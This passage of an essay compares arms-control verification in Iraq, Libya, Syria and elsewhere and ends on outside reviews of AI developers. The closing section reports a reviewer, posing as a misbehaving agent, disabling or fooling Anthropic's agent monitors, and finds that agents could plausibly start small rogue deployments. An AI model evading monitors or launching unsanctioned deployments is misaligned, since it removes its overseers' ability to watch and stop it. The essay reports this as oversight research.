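The IAEA's Board expressed serious concern but didn't find South Korea in non-compliance. Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the agency's safeguards department at the time, later criticised this as a bad precedent. His criticism was fair on grounds of consistency, since the experiments clearly broke South Korea's reporting obligations. But the experiments were weak evidence about South Korea's current conduct. Inspectors found no sign that the work had continued, and in 2008 the agency drew its broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

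In August 2002, an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret sites at Natanz and Arak. In October 2003, under pressure from the Board, Iran gave the agency what it called a full picture of its nuclear activities. The agency's report that November described undeclared work going back 18 years, including centrifuge tests and a small amount of plutonium separation. Iran signed the Additional Protocol in December. Up to that point, this could have been South Korea's case on a larger scale, but early in 2004 inspectors learned that Iran had left out the designs it received in the 1990s for a more advanced centrifuge.

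Iran had also kept inspectors from taking samples at a workshop in Tehran until it had extensively renovated the building. The samples still contained enriched uranium. Iran said the highly enriched particles came from second-hand imported equipment, and the agency later found evidence that largely supported this. So even the most alarming laboratory result in the case didn't show that Iran had produced highly enriched uranium, as it had first seemed to suggest. It was harder to find an innocent explanation for the missing centrifuge designs.

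### Two Syrian governments and one set of weapons

Syria comes closest to an experiment, because one government hid chemical weapons and another is helping inspectors look for them. Bashar al-Assad's government joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes after a nerve gas attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. According to the May 2026 edition of *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, a monthly report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), inspectors have verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

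Few parties have ever given up as much as Assad did, but he would otherwise have faced air strikes. Giving up the declared weapons was in his interest whether or not he meant to keep others, so it didn't meet Spence's condition for a costly signal. The OPCW has raised 26 questions about the declaration since 2014, and by May 2026 it had resolved only seven. According to the OPCW's March edition, its investigators have also concluded that there are reasonable grounds to believe a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder on the town of Kafr Zeita in October 2016, when Syria had been a member for three years. *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), a decision by the OPCW's Executive Council, refers to "more than 11 years of obstruction" by Assad's government.

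The findings multiplied after Assad fell in December 2024. According to UN News' *Syria*, the new government said that by June 2026 it had helped inspectors make 32 visits and given them over 60,000 pages of records. In May, inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria counted 54 bombs like those Assad's forces used in 2017 and 25 ground-launched munitions like those that hit the Damascus suburbs in 2013, according to Arab 48's *سورية* (2026). It had also detained 18 people connected with the programme. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions whose destruction the OPCW had verified since 2014, according to a UN official in L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026).

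Syria's nuclear case changed just as quickly. Israel had bombed a building in the Syrian desert in 2007, and Assad's government denied that it was a reactor. In July 2026 the new authorities told the IAEA about a second, previously secret site. Inspectors found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. They also confirmed that cooling equipment at the bombed site was consistent with a reactor. Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) quotes the agency's head as saying the reactor could have produced material for nuclear weapons.

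Judged by the number of weapons found, 2026 would be one of the worst years in Syria's record, and more such years will probably follow. The OPCW suspects that over 100 locations were involved in the chemical programme, in addition to the 26 that Assad declared. By May its teams had visited more than 20 places and judged that at least four might have to be declared. At that rate, 100 more locations would produce about 20 more that might have to be declared, although inspectors probably began with the most promising. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), an article for the Syrian state news agency, reports that in early November a team identified more equipment that was probably connected with the weapons.

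None of this shows that the new government is beyond suspicion. The weapons incriminate Assad, so revealing them harms his successors much less than admitting something they had done. The new government has also gained a great deal. In July 2026 the OPCW's Executive Council restored the voting rights that Syria lost in 2021, rewarding Syria's "constructive engagement", according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). A day earlier, the United States had said it would take Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

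According to the OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the 2021 suspension of Syria's voting rights was to last until Syria had completed a set of measures, which included declaring all its chemical weapons and resolving every question about its original declaration. In November 2025 the member states changed these terms, allowing the Council to restore the rights in view of "any progress made". The change was reasonable, because the new government can't quickly produce an inventory that its predecessor spent years concealing. But Syria had still completed none of the measures by May 2026, so an auditor should read the restored rights as a reward for helping, not as a judgement that Syria's declaration is complete.

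Matters that could embarrass the new authorities themselves are more informative. Inspectors learned early in 2026 that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site near Aleppo. The army opened an investigation, and Syria has sent the OPCW its preliminary findings. The uranium is another such matter. Soha's *Hàng tấn uranium hé lộ hoạt động hạt nhân bí mật* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, describes a US-brokered deal to remove it. A few days later, Syria's foreign minister announced that it would stay under Syrian control for peaceful purposes. Syria may legally keep declared uranium under inspection, but the announcement gives the IAEA a reason to keep checking a government that has so far been very helpful.

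| Case | What came to light | Who surfaced it | When the violation took place | What the state did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1992–93 | More plutonium work than it had declared; two suspected waste sites | Inspectors' samples and American satellite pictures | In the past, with concealment continuing | Refused access and announced that it would leave the treaty |
| South Africa, 1991–93 | Six dismantled bombs | Its president | Before it joined the treaty | Opened weapons sites and records |
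| South Korea, 2004 | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | The government, after inspectors had asked questions | In the past, most recently in 2000 | Explained the work and let inspectors check |
| Iran, 2003–04 | 18 years of undeclared work; then missing centrifuge designs | Exiles, then inspectors | Partly recent, with some concealment continuing | Disclosed a lot, but late and incompletely |
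| Libya, 2003–04 | Nuclear and chemical weapons programmes | The government, after secret talks | Until shortly before the announcement | Gave up equipment, materials and bomb designs |
| Libya, 2011–12 | Chemical shells missing from the 2004 declaration | A new government | Old weapons, hidden for almost eight years | Declared and destroyed them |
| Syria under Assad, 2013–24 | Gaps in its chemical declaration; further attacks | Inspectors | Continuing | Obstructed inspectors and kept revising its account |
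| Syria, 2025–26 | Undeclared munitions, uranium and a secret reactor | A new government and inspectors, working together | Under the previous government | Opened sites and began destroying munitions |

### What makes a finding informative

Suppose an old violation comes to light, either because the party reported it or because the auditor discovered it. Assume there is a 70% chance that the party reported it if the party now complies, and a 20% chance if the party is performing. An auditor who previously thought compliance and performance equally likely should then be 78% confident of compliance if the party reported the violation, and 27% confident if the auditor discovered the same violation.

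The difference shrinks if the party knew that the auditor was about to discover the violation. If 60% of performers would report it in that situation, the same report raises the auditor's confidence only from 50% to 54%. South Korea's disclosure falls between these two cases, because inspectors were already asking about the laboratory.

It also matters whether the violation came before or after the party promised to comply. South Africa's bombs were evidence about a policy it had abandoned, while a chlorine attack in 2016 was evidence about Syria's conduct as a member of the convention. An auditor should treat continued hiding as a current violation too, even if the party has made no new weapons for years.

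An omission becomes more serious once a party claims to have told the auditor everything. Before that claim, it may mean only that the party hasn't disclosed the item yet, but afterwards it means the party has passed up its easiest chance to do so. This is why Iran's missing centrifuge designs, which were only drawings, counted for more than many of the larger activities it had just admitted. Honest parties do forget things, so one omission isn't conclusive, but an honest party should be able to explain it and provide the missing material quickly.

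How the party responds after a finding may be the most useful evidence. A finding usually suggests somewhere else to look, such as another building, or someone to question, such as the engineer who signed the order. South Africa let inspectors follow such leads, while North Korea stopped them at the two waste sites. Allowing inspectors to follow a lead is risky for a party that is only performing cooperation, because neither side knows in advance where the lead will end and rehearsed answers won't help much.

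The size of a violation helps less than one might expect in judging whether cooperation is real, because a party that has truly changed may have serious violations to disclose, and a careful cheat may leave only a trace. Size should still affect how urgently the auditor acts, since six bombs are more dangerous than 200 milligrams of uranium.

A finding supports the view that the party is now complying when the party revealed it before the auditor was likely to find it, the violation ended before the party promised to obey, and the auditor is free to follow it up. It counts against the party when the auditor had to discover it, it contradicts a supposedly complete account, and the party then restricts access. Many findings will be mixed. Libya produced one finding of each kind.

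### Libya's real renunciation and false declaration

In December 2003, after nine months of secret negotiations with Britain and the United States, Muammar Gaddafi's government announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. An auditor should have been cautious. In October, during the talks, the two countries had arranged the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Gaddafi also had a strong motive to look cooperative, because he wanted an end to sanctions.

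Libya's next steps were hard to fake. In January 2004 an American aircraft carried nuclear equipment and the designs for a bomb out of the country. Libya then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, destroyed more than 3,000 empty chemical bombs and declared roughly 25 tonnes of mustard agent. Inspectors could trace Libya's foreign suppliers, which helped expose the network that had also supplied Iran. By these tests the renunciation was probably real, and nothing found after Gaddafi's fall suggests that he restarted the nuclear programme.

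The chemical declaration was false, however. In 2011 the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found chemical weapons Gaddafi hadn't declared. Inspectors confirmed in January 2012 that these included several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, mostly artillery shells.

Suppose inspectors had discovered the shells in 2007. Libya hadn't reported them, it was still hiding them, and they were missing from a declaration that should have been complete. An auditor applying the rule would have concluded that Libya's cooperation was a performance. That conclusion would have been right about the chemical declaration but badly wrong about the nuclear renunciation, which mattered more.

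The rule therefore works only if the auditor applies it to one obligation at a time. Hidden shells are nearly conclusive evidence that a chemical declaration is incomplete, but much weaker evidence that the state is hiding centrifuges. If a state faking its nuclear renunciation is twice as likely to have hidden shells as a sincere one, an auditor who was 90% confident that the renunciation was real should lower that to 82%. This would justify inspecting the nuclear sites again, but not concluding that the whole agreement was a fraud.

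Nobody has established why Libya left out the shells. They held little mustard agent compared with the amount Libya had declared, which makes a deliberate plan seem odd. But they were ready to fire, while the bulk agent was in storage containers, so Gaddafi may have wanted a reserve. Or an officer may have kept them without telling the people who wrote the declaration. The best way to find out in 2007 would have been to ask for the depot's records and the names of its commanders, and to see how quickly Libya produced them.

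Libya was also slow to destroy the mustard agent it had declared. It began only in October 2010, years after it had received most of the sanctions relief it wanted, and stopped in early 2011 when equipment failed and war broke out. Libya could have been slow because it lost interest once it had been rewarded, or because the engineering was difficult.

Libya's shells and most of Syria's hidden weapons came to light because the governments that hid them fell. The table can't include governments that hid weapons successfully and stayed in power, or the many states that accepted wider inspections without much happening. These six states are well known because something went wrong, so they can't show how often openness leads to trouble. The telling features of a finding are also easier to pick out once the outcome is known.

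A fairer test would apply the rule to a finding before anyone knows what it means. The 75 cylinders missing near Aleppo are a possible case, because in May 2026 the OPCW was still waiting for the full results of Syria's investigation.

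## Iraq, 1991 to 2003: cooperation misread in both directions

For twelve years, inspectors and governments had to judge Iraq's cooperation without knowing whether it was genuine. In the summer of 1995 some governments were close to accepting Iraq's false account of its weapons, and in 2003 others rejected an account that was largely true. After the invasion, American forces captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings with his advisers, so historians can now compare what Iraq's leaders were doing with what outsiders believed at the time.

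### The secret destruction of 1991

The ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave Iraq a few weeks to declare its weapons. In a lecture at the University of Oxford, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer described the argument this caused in Baghdad. The scientists wanted to declare everything, because inspectors could go anywhere and it is hard to hide programmes with thousands of employees. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's powerful son-in-law, disagreed, and Iraq declared only what it thought foreigners already knew.

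The plan soon went wrong when inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying equipment that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Blix, then head of the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered officials a way out by suggesting they might have misread the resolution. They insisted there was no programme, then admitted to one within days.

Iraq still had thousands of chemical weapons, and some biological ones, that inspectors hadn't found. In late June the government decided to destroy banned weapons secretly instead of handing them over. It admitted this only in March 1992, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *UK Iraq strategy 1990 to 2000*, part of Britain's official investigation of the war. Iraq then disclosed that it had concealed 85 missiles, more than 130 warheads and eight launchers.

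The destruction was a large step towards compliance, but the way Iraq carried it out made it almost impossible to prove. Iraq told the Security Council in a 1997 letter that it had kept no records because "it was not foreseen that Iraq needed to prove the destruction to anybody". Iraq's account of the destruction was also partly false. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which quotes the letter, notes that Iraq hid some missile-making tools and that at least three missiles survived that summer.

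In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to preserve its future options, and only secondarily because it feared revealing its past. This was a sensible reading at the time. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, recalled that Saddam had at first ordered the work to resume, and Obeidi assumed that the early cover-ups were meant to protect it. By 1993 he had concluded that little was left to protect. Braut-Hegghammer found that the CIA kept its judgement after the conditions that justified it had gone, because nobody seriously revisited it as Iraq's conduct changed.

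### Progress up to the summer of 1995

As early as 1992, UN inspectors were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's banned weapons no longer threatened the region. The remaining work was to establish how many weapons Iraq had once had and where each had gone.

In November 1993, after two years of objections, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring of its key facilities. Its leaders hoped the Security Council would lift sanctions in return, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter on Iraq in a book about coercion. The Council did not, and a disappointing inspectors' report followed in September 1994. Saddam then moved troops towards Kuwait, hoping to trade their withdrawal for sanctions relief. He backed down when the Council stayed united.

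France and Russia wanted to lift sanctions gradually, as a reward for partial compliance, while the United States and Britain wanted to wait until inspectors had verified complete disarmament. Saddam thought the American and British approach would never end. When an adviser told him early in 1995 that inspectors had new questions about missiles, he complained that if they closed a file and then went looking for its key, they hadn't really closed it.

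By then the inspectors also had strong evidence of a biological weapons programme. Tariq Aziz, a senior minister, wanted to admit it because he thought France and Russia couldn't defend Iraq while its account had such a large gap. Hussein Kamel warned that an admission would reopen every other file, since Iraq had hidden its biological work inside its chemical declarations. As a compromise, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had made biological agents in bulk but denied ever putting them into weapons.

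The claim was odd because Iraq had little reason to produce so much agent and then not use it. Yet relations were improving, and Council members were discussing sanctions relief. A government that judged Iraq by the trend would have seen four years of growing cooperation and a recent admission against Iraq's own interest. It would have correctly concluded that Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons, but it would also have mistakenly believed the declaration.

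### Hussein Kamel's defection

On 7 August 1995 Hussein Kamel fled to Jordan after quarrelling with Saddam's relatives. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about the biological warheads, a crash effort to build a nuclear bomb in 1990, and the network that had bought equipment in Europe. He also said that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons, but this claim got much less attention.

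Officials in Baghdad didn't know how much Kamel would reveal. Within a week they had drawn up a list of the secrets he knew, and Iraq admitted them all. Staff packed documents, computer disks and centrifuge parts into boxes, drove them to his chicken farm and locked them in a henhouse. On 18 August a security officer hinted to inspectors that they should look there.

The documents were real, but the story that Kamel had hidden them on his own was false. In a 2004 reassessment that *Sanctions with Inspectors* draws on, the CIA concluded that the handover had been a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and that major concealment ended the year of the handover. At the time, however, the handover increased distrust of Iraq. Inspectors learned that Iraq had fooled them about matters they hadn't suspected, and analysts concluded that it gave up secrets only when caught.

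UNSCOM, the UN commission, had to re-examine the events of 1991 and 1992. According to the Iraq Inquiry, UNSCOM investigators dug up destruction sites and interviewed the people who had worked there. Some of the evidence supported Iraq's account, but Iraq changed the date on which it said it had destroyed its launchers, and several times revised the locations where it said it had filled and destroyed warheads. Inconsistencies like these would arise whether a party was honestly reconstructing an unrecorded operation or inventing details.

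### The breakdown of 1998

The new openness was brief. The Washington Institute, a think tank, described an "about face" in early 1996, when Iraq resumed its deceptive practices. This is hard to reconcile with the CIA's later view that major concealment had ended, unless the inspectors were by then asking for something different. They had begun to investigate how Iraq hid things, which led them to military sites, Saddam's palaces and the security services that protected him. Iraq could therefore have become less cooperative at a time when it had less to hide.

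Iraq's leaders were also losing hope that cooperation would be rewarded. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the American secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In August 1998 Iraq stopped cooperating, though it briefly relented in November under threat of attack. The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

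At a meeting shortly before the break, Saddam worried that his own advisers might think he still had hidden weapons. "We have nothing; not even one screw," he told them.

With no inspectors in Iraq, foreign analysts had to guess what was happening. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) suggests that they may have wrongly assumed that production and capabilities kept growing regardless of what inspections had achieved. But Braut-Hegghammer found records showing that when Iraqi scientists proposed new weapons programmes during these years, officials told them to stop because the work would break UN resolutions and risk punishment.

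### What Blix told the Council

Inspectors returned in November 2002, when Iraq faced a serious threat of invasion. Iraq submitted a declaration of some 12,000 pages on 7 December. On 27 January 2003 Blix, now leading the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that Iraq was cooperating on process, notably by opening every site they had asked to see. He was much more critical on substance, saying that most of the declaration reprinted earlier documents and that it didn't seem to contain new evidence that would settle the old questions.

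One of his examples shows how a cooperative act could make Iraq look worse. In 1998 an inspector found an air force document listing the bombs Iraq had used against Iran, but Iraqi officials took it from her. Iraq later handed it over. The document listed 13,000 chemical bombs, while Iraq had declared 19,500. That left 6,500 bombs, holding about 1,000 tonnes of agent, unaccounted for.

In another example that looked like deliberate deception, Iraq resubmitted an earlier document with its pages renumbered and without a table showing its import of about 650 kilograms of bacterial growth medium. Braut-Hegghammer found that officials removed historical information from parts of the declaration because they feared that anything ambiguous would help those who wanted a war. That may explain the missing table, but an auditor who noticed the new page numbers could hardly have been expected to guess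 it.

Blix's *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* was more favourable. His teams had made more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites, all without notice, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew they were coming. The samples tested so far matched Iraq's declarations. Iraq had also named 83 people who took part in the chemical destruction of 1991. Blix counted this as cooperation on substance, because inspectors could question them about an event that had left no records. But few Iraqis would agree to be interviewed without an official or a tape recorder in the room.

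By 7 March, Blix was describing Iraq's recent cooperation as "active" or even "proactive", according to UN News' *Blix welcomes accelerated cooperation by Iraq, but says unresolved issues remain* (2003). Iraq had begun destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which had flown up to 183 kilometres in tests when the limit was 150. It had destroyed 34 of them, according to PBS NewsHour's *Blix, ElBaradei Deliver Mixed Report on Iraqi Disarmament* (2003). Destroying working missiles weakened Iraq's defences while an invasion force was on its border. Yet Blix also said that the new initiatives weren't the "immediate" cooperation the Council had demanded, and that the remaining tasks would take months, as the Iraq Inquiry records.

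He presented a draft work programme for those tasks on 19 March. The invasion began the next day.

### How Washington read the same conduct

American officials gave Iraq little credit for letting inspectors in. On 5 February Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the Council that Iraq had prepared for inspections by cleaning up sites. Blix publicly doubted one of Powell's examples, trucks at a munitions depot that analysts had identified as chemical decontamination vehicles. The satellite pictures were taken weeks apart, and Blix thought the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

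Iraq did tidy up before inspections, and its officials had told staff not to mention nerve gas in any communication. To outsiders, this looked like a cover-up. In Braut-Hegghammer's account, the officials had no nerve gas and were trying to avoid leaving any trace that someone could cite as a violation.

Once analysts assumed that Iraq cleaned every site in advance, they could learn nothing from an empty site, because they expected it to be empty whether or not Iraq had weapons. In the earlier arithmetic, this sets the likelihood ratio to 1. Suppose an analyst was 90% sure in November 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons. If there was a 50% chance that 400 surprise inspections would miss them, finding nothing should have lowered the estimate to 82%. If the chance was only 10%, the estimate should have fallen to 47%. Reasonable people could disagree about which chance was more realistic, but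 the estimate should have fallen in either case.

A 2006 CIA review, obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), blamed analysts for not looking at Iraq's behaviour "through an Iraqi prism". Time magazine summarised the agency's explanation as saying that Saddam had lied about having weapons of mass destruction in the past, so the CIA believed he was still lying. The WMD Commission, an official American inquiry, found no sign that intelligence agencies had distorted the evidence; they had believed their own reports, which were wrong.

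Some politicians may not have been waiting for evidence. George W. Bush said in April 2002 that he had made up his mind that Saddam had to go. In March 2003, according to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, he held privately that American forces would invade even if Saddam left the country. Better analysis of Iraq's cooperation might not have changed the decision to invade.

### What the searchers found

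In September 2004, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, reported that Iraq had essentially destroyed its banned weapons capability in 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of the report (2004), American estimates of Iraq's weapons had been mostly wrong, but the analysis of Saddam's intentions was probably right. He hoped to rebuild some of his capability once sanctions ended.

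Iraq's declaration also had flaws. Its missiles broke the range limit, it had imported rocket engines illegally, and over the following years American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions left from the 1980s, though none of those munitions showed that Iraq had a current programme. Iraq had complied with the most important part of the rule, largely because of outside pressure, and there was good reason to doubt it would keep complying without that pressure.

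According to The Vindicator's 2004 press report *The CIA misread Saddam*, Saddam also misjudged American intentions, partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. If he believed the Americans already knew he had no weapons, their questions would have seemed like a pretext. Iraqi scientists apparently saw the questions that way. After the war, some were surprised when a former inspector asked about missing materials, because they had assumed nobody really cared about the answer.

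### The cheater's dilemma

Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, offers an explanation for why Iraq kept looking guilty. Revealing more about its past programmes proved that its earlier declarations had been lies and made the Council less willing to lift sanctions, but sanctions also stayed if Iraq kept denying the programmes. Iraq was also hiding crimes, such as testing biological weapons on political prisoners, and officials discussed the Nuremberg trials among themselves.

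The other part of her explanation is disobedience. In 2003 Saddam's government ordered full cooperation, and senior officials spent hours pleading with their staff to believe that the order was genuine. Some still didn't comply, and a few hid centrifuge designs and other documents in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the regime to fall. An inspector who dug up such a document would naturally have blamed the government.

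*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of this account but argues that it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Pressure works only if the party believes that giving in will end it. The chapter calls the difficulty of convincing the party of this the "assurance dilemma". Its main evidence is that Iraq's admissions followed what inspectors could already prove. The best example is August 1995, when Kamel's defection made keeping secrets pointless and Iraq rushed to release them.

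By itself, that pattern doesn't show why Iraq was hiding things. A party that still had weapons would also confess only when caught. The recordings are better evidence, because they show Saddam and his advisers discussing how to get sanctions lifted and doubting that they ever would be. But by the chapter's own account, the theory doesn't explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, when its leaders had very little reason to expect relief.

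Blix was less sympathetic. He told the Council in February 2003 that if Iraq had cooperated properly in 1991, disarmament could have been short and Iraq could have avoided a decade of sanctions. He may well be right about 1991, when American policy was less settled and the inspectors had not yet caught Iraq lying, but it is much less clear that full honesty would have helped after 1997.

### Two rival explanations

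Another theory is that Saddam deliberately left his enemies unsure whether Iraq had disarmed. According to the Iraq Survey Group, he believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's massed infantry attacks in the 1980s, and that missile strikes on Tehran had forced Iran to accept a ceasefire. He therefore had a reason not to look disarmed. In 2004 he told an FBI interviewer that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would respond to his refusal to admit inspectors.

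This is a plausible reason for refusing inspections between 1998 and 2002, but it fits the final months badly. A government that wants its neighbours to fear its weapons shouldn't publicly deny having any and let inspectors into its palaces. Early in 2002 Iraqi officials also considered publishing their old weapons declarations in newspapers to rebut American and British claims. In the records Braut-Hegghammer read, they decided against it because they worried about exposing former suppliers, breaking non-proliferation treaties and revealing details of their missiles, and nobody mentioned a need to keep up a bluff about active programmes.

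A third explanation is that Iraq was protecting Saddam. The services that had hidden weapons also guarded him against coups and assassination, so an inspector who mapped how they worked could have helped someone kill him. Iraqi officials suspected that foreign spies were using the inspections, and American officials acknowledged in January 1999 that they had gathered intelligence through UNSCOM. The fear was reasonable, though it was also a convenient excuse.

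This account probably best explains the confrontations of 1996 to 1998. It does less to explain Iraq's original decision to hide weapons in 1991 or its false claim of July 1995. The security services link the periods, however. They had carried out much of the secret destruction, so Iraq couldn't fully explain what had happened to its weapons without exposing those services.

The explanations therefore seem to apply to different periods. Iraq may have blocked inspectors first to protect its future options, then to hide its past, and later to protect its leader. All three led to locked doors and missing documents, so observers could hold one view of Iraq's motives for a long time without noticing that it had become wrong.

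### How an auditor can teach a party to hide

A party that cares only about the consequences, like the plant deciding whether to report a spill, will admit a past violation when admitting it does the party less harm, on average, than hiding it. Suppose discovery would prolong sanctions by three years and admission by two. The party will then admit only violations that have more than a two-thirds chance of being discovered. If admission would prolong sanctions by only six months, the party will admit any violation with more than a one-sixth chance of being discovered.

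Suppose the party has stopped all its violations but has ten old secrets, whose chances of discovery are 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%. Under the harsher policy it admits three of them. The auditor can expect to discover two or three of the other seven, and each discovery will prove that the declaration was false. Under the milder policy the party admits eight, and the auditor will probably discover neither of the other two.

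The same party, with the same past, will lie to an auditor that punishes admissions and confess to one that doesn't. The harsh auditor may respond to the lies by becoming harsher, so that the party admits even less. Iraq's relations with the Security Council after 1995 seem to have followed this course. The inspectors were right that Iraq had lied repeatedly, but it lied partly because it expected every admission to count against it.

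If sanctions will continue whatever the party admits or hides, it may as well send the inspectors home and avoid intrusive, humiliating inspections. Saddam described this choice.

### The risk of rewarding false admissions

One objection to rewarding disclosure is that the audited party will perform for the reward. If the Security Council had eased sanctions on Iraq in July 1995, it would have rewarded a declaration that concealed biological warheads, and Hussein Kamel's defection a month later would have embarrassed everyone who had voted to ease them. Saddam might also have used the resulting revenue to rebuild his weapons programmes.

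The example of the ten secrets has the same weakness. A party with an active weapons programme could admit the same eight old secrets under the milder policy and keep quiet about the programme. The auditor would learn a lot about the party's past from these admissions, but almost nothing about what it is doing now.

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by reducing the penalty for an admission without reducing inspections. The UN's plan for Iraq allowed for this, because monitoring was supposed to continue indefinitely after sanctions ended. A false declaration would then have earned Iraq some relief, but inspectors could still have looked for the warheads. The auditor should also penalize discovered violations much more heavily than admitted ones, since a party has no reason to confess if both penalties are mild.

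But Iraq might have taken the relief and then expelled the inspectors, and the Council would have struggled to agree on new sanctions. Temporary relief is safer because it ends unless the party keeps cooperating. The Council offered something like this in December 1999, saying it could suspend sanctions if Iraq cooperated and made progress on the main remaining tasks, but Iraq refused to admit inspectors for nearly three more years.

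This refusal counts against the idea that Iraq lacked only a believable offer. But the offer came a year after the bombing. By then, removing Saddam was official US policy, and smuggling and oil sales were already weakening the sanctions. Nobody knows whether Saddam would have accepted the offer in 1993, when he had just agreed to long-term monitoring and was hoping for something in return.

The inspectors couldn't have made such an offer themselves. They could report that Iraq had disarmed, but only the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, could lift the sanctions. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, later said that its biggest problem had been persuading the Iraqis to cooperate, because American leaders were politically unable to let the sanctions be lifted.

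## What AI developers have opened to outside review, and what reviewers found

Outsiders who review AI developers have mostly worked by invitation, and the developer has decided what they may see. The UN inspectors in Iraq, by contrast, had the authority of a Security Council resolution. Developers have given reviewers much more access over time. In October 2025, they mainly saw a draft safety report and its supporting evidence. Within a year, they had worked inside the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI with access to internal systems.

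Most of these reviews judged whether the evidence supported a developer's claim about the safety of its models, and few tested compliance with a law. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, carried out most of the reviews. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for the work, though developers give it access to their models and credits to run them.

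### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting against its developer's wishes would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that this risk was very low for two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It described the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. It released the report with an internal review and an external review by METR.

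According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and sample data from earlier tests. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its judgement would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic responded, but METR couldn't publish the answers to the checklist.

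METR agreed that the risk was very low, but didn't accept all of Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought it possible, though unlikely, that the model would act on bad goals by something like instinct, without writing out any reasoning that a test could catch.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, because Anthropic had dealt with many of METR's objections in the meantime. This is good for safety, but someone who counted only the published issues would miss at least 11 of those METR raised. Anthropic made small redactions and marked each one in the text. METR judged them justified, and when it asked for a public summary of one that mattered to its conclusions, Anthropic added the summary.

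The next review covered a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted version, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the drafts it received in February and March, so readers could see what had changed.

Early in 2026 a METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Acting as a misbehaving agent, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), but monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have raised the alarm almost immediately. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same.

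METR made its first clearly adverse finding in May 2026. Anthropic had argued in a February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR wrote that it did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of its staff about how they used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much about risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

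METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field since its release. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk but hadn't shown it in the report. If METR had asked only whether the conclusion was true, it would have passed the report.

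Anthropic had also shared non-public material with METR for the review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but recommends reading the original review, which covers the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

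### Four companies in one report

Also in May, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw "chain of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem. Each also told METR how it used and monitored AI internally.

METR assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small ones in February and March, but couldn't have made them hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months.

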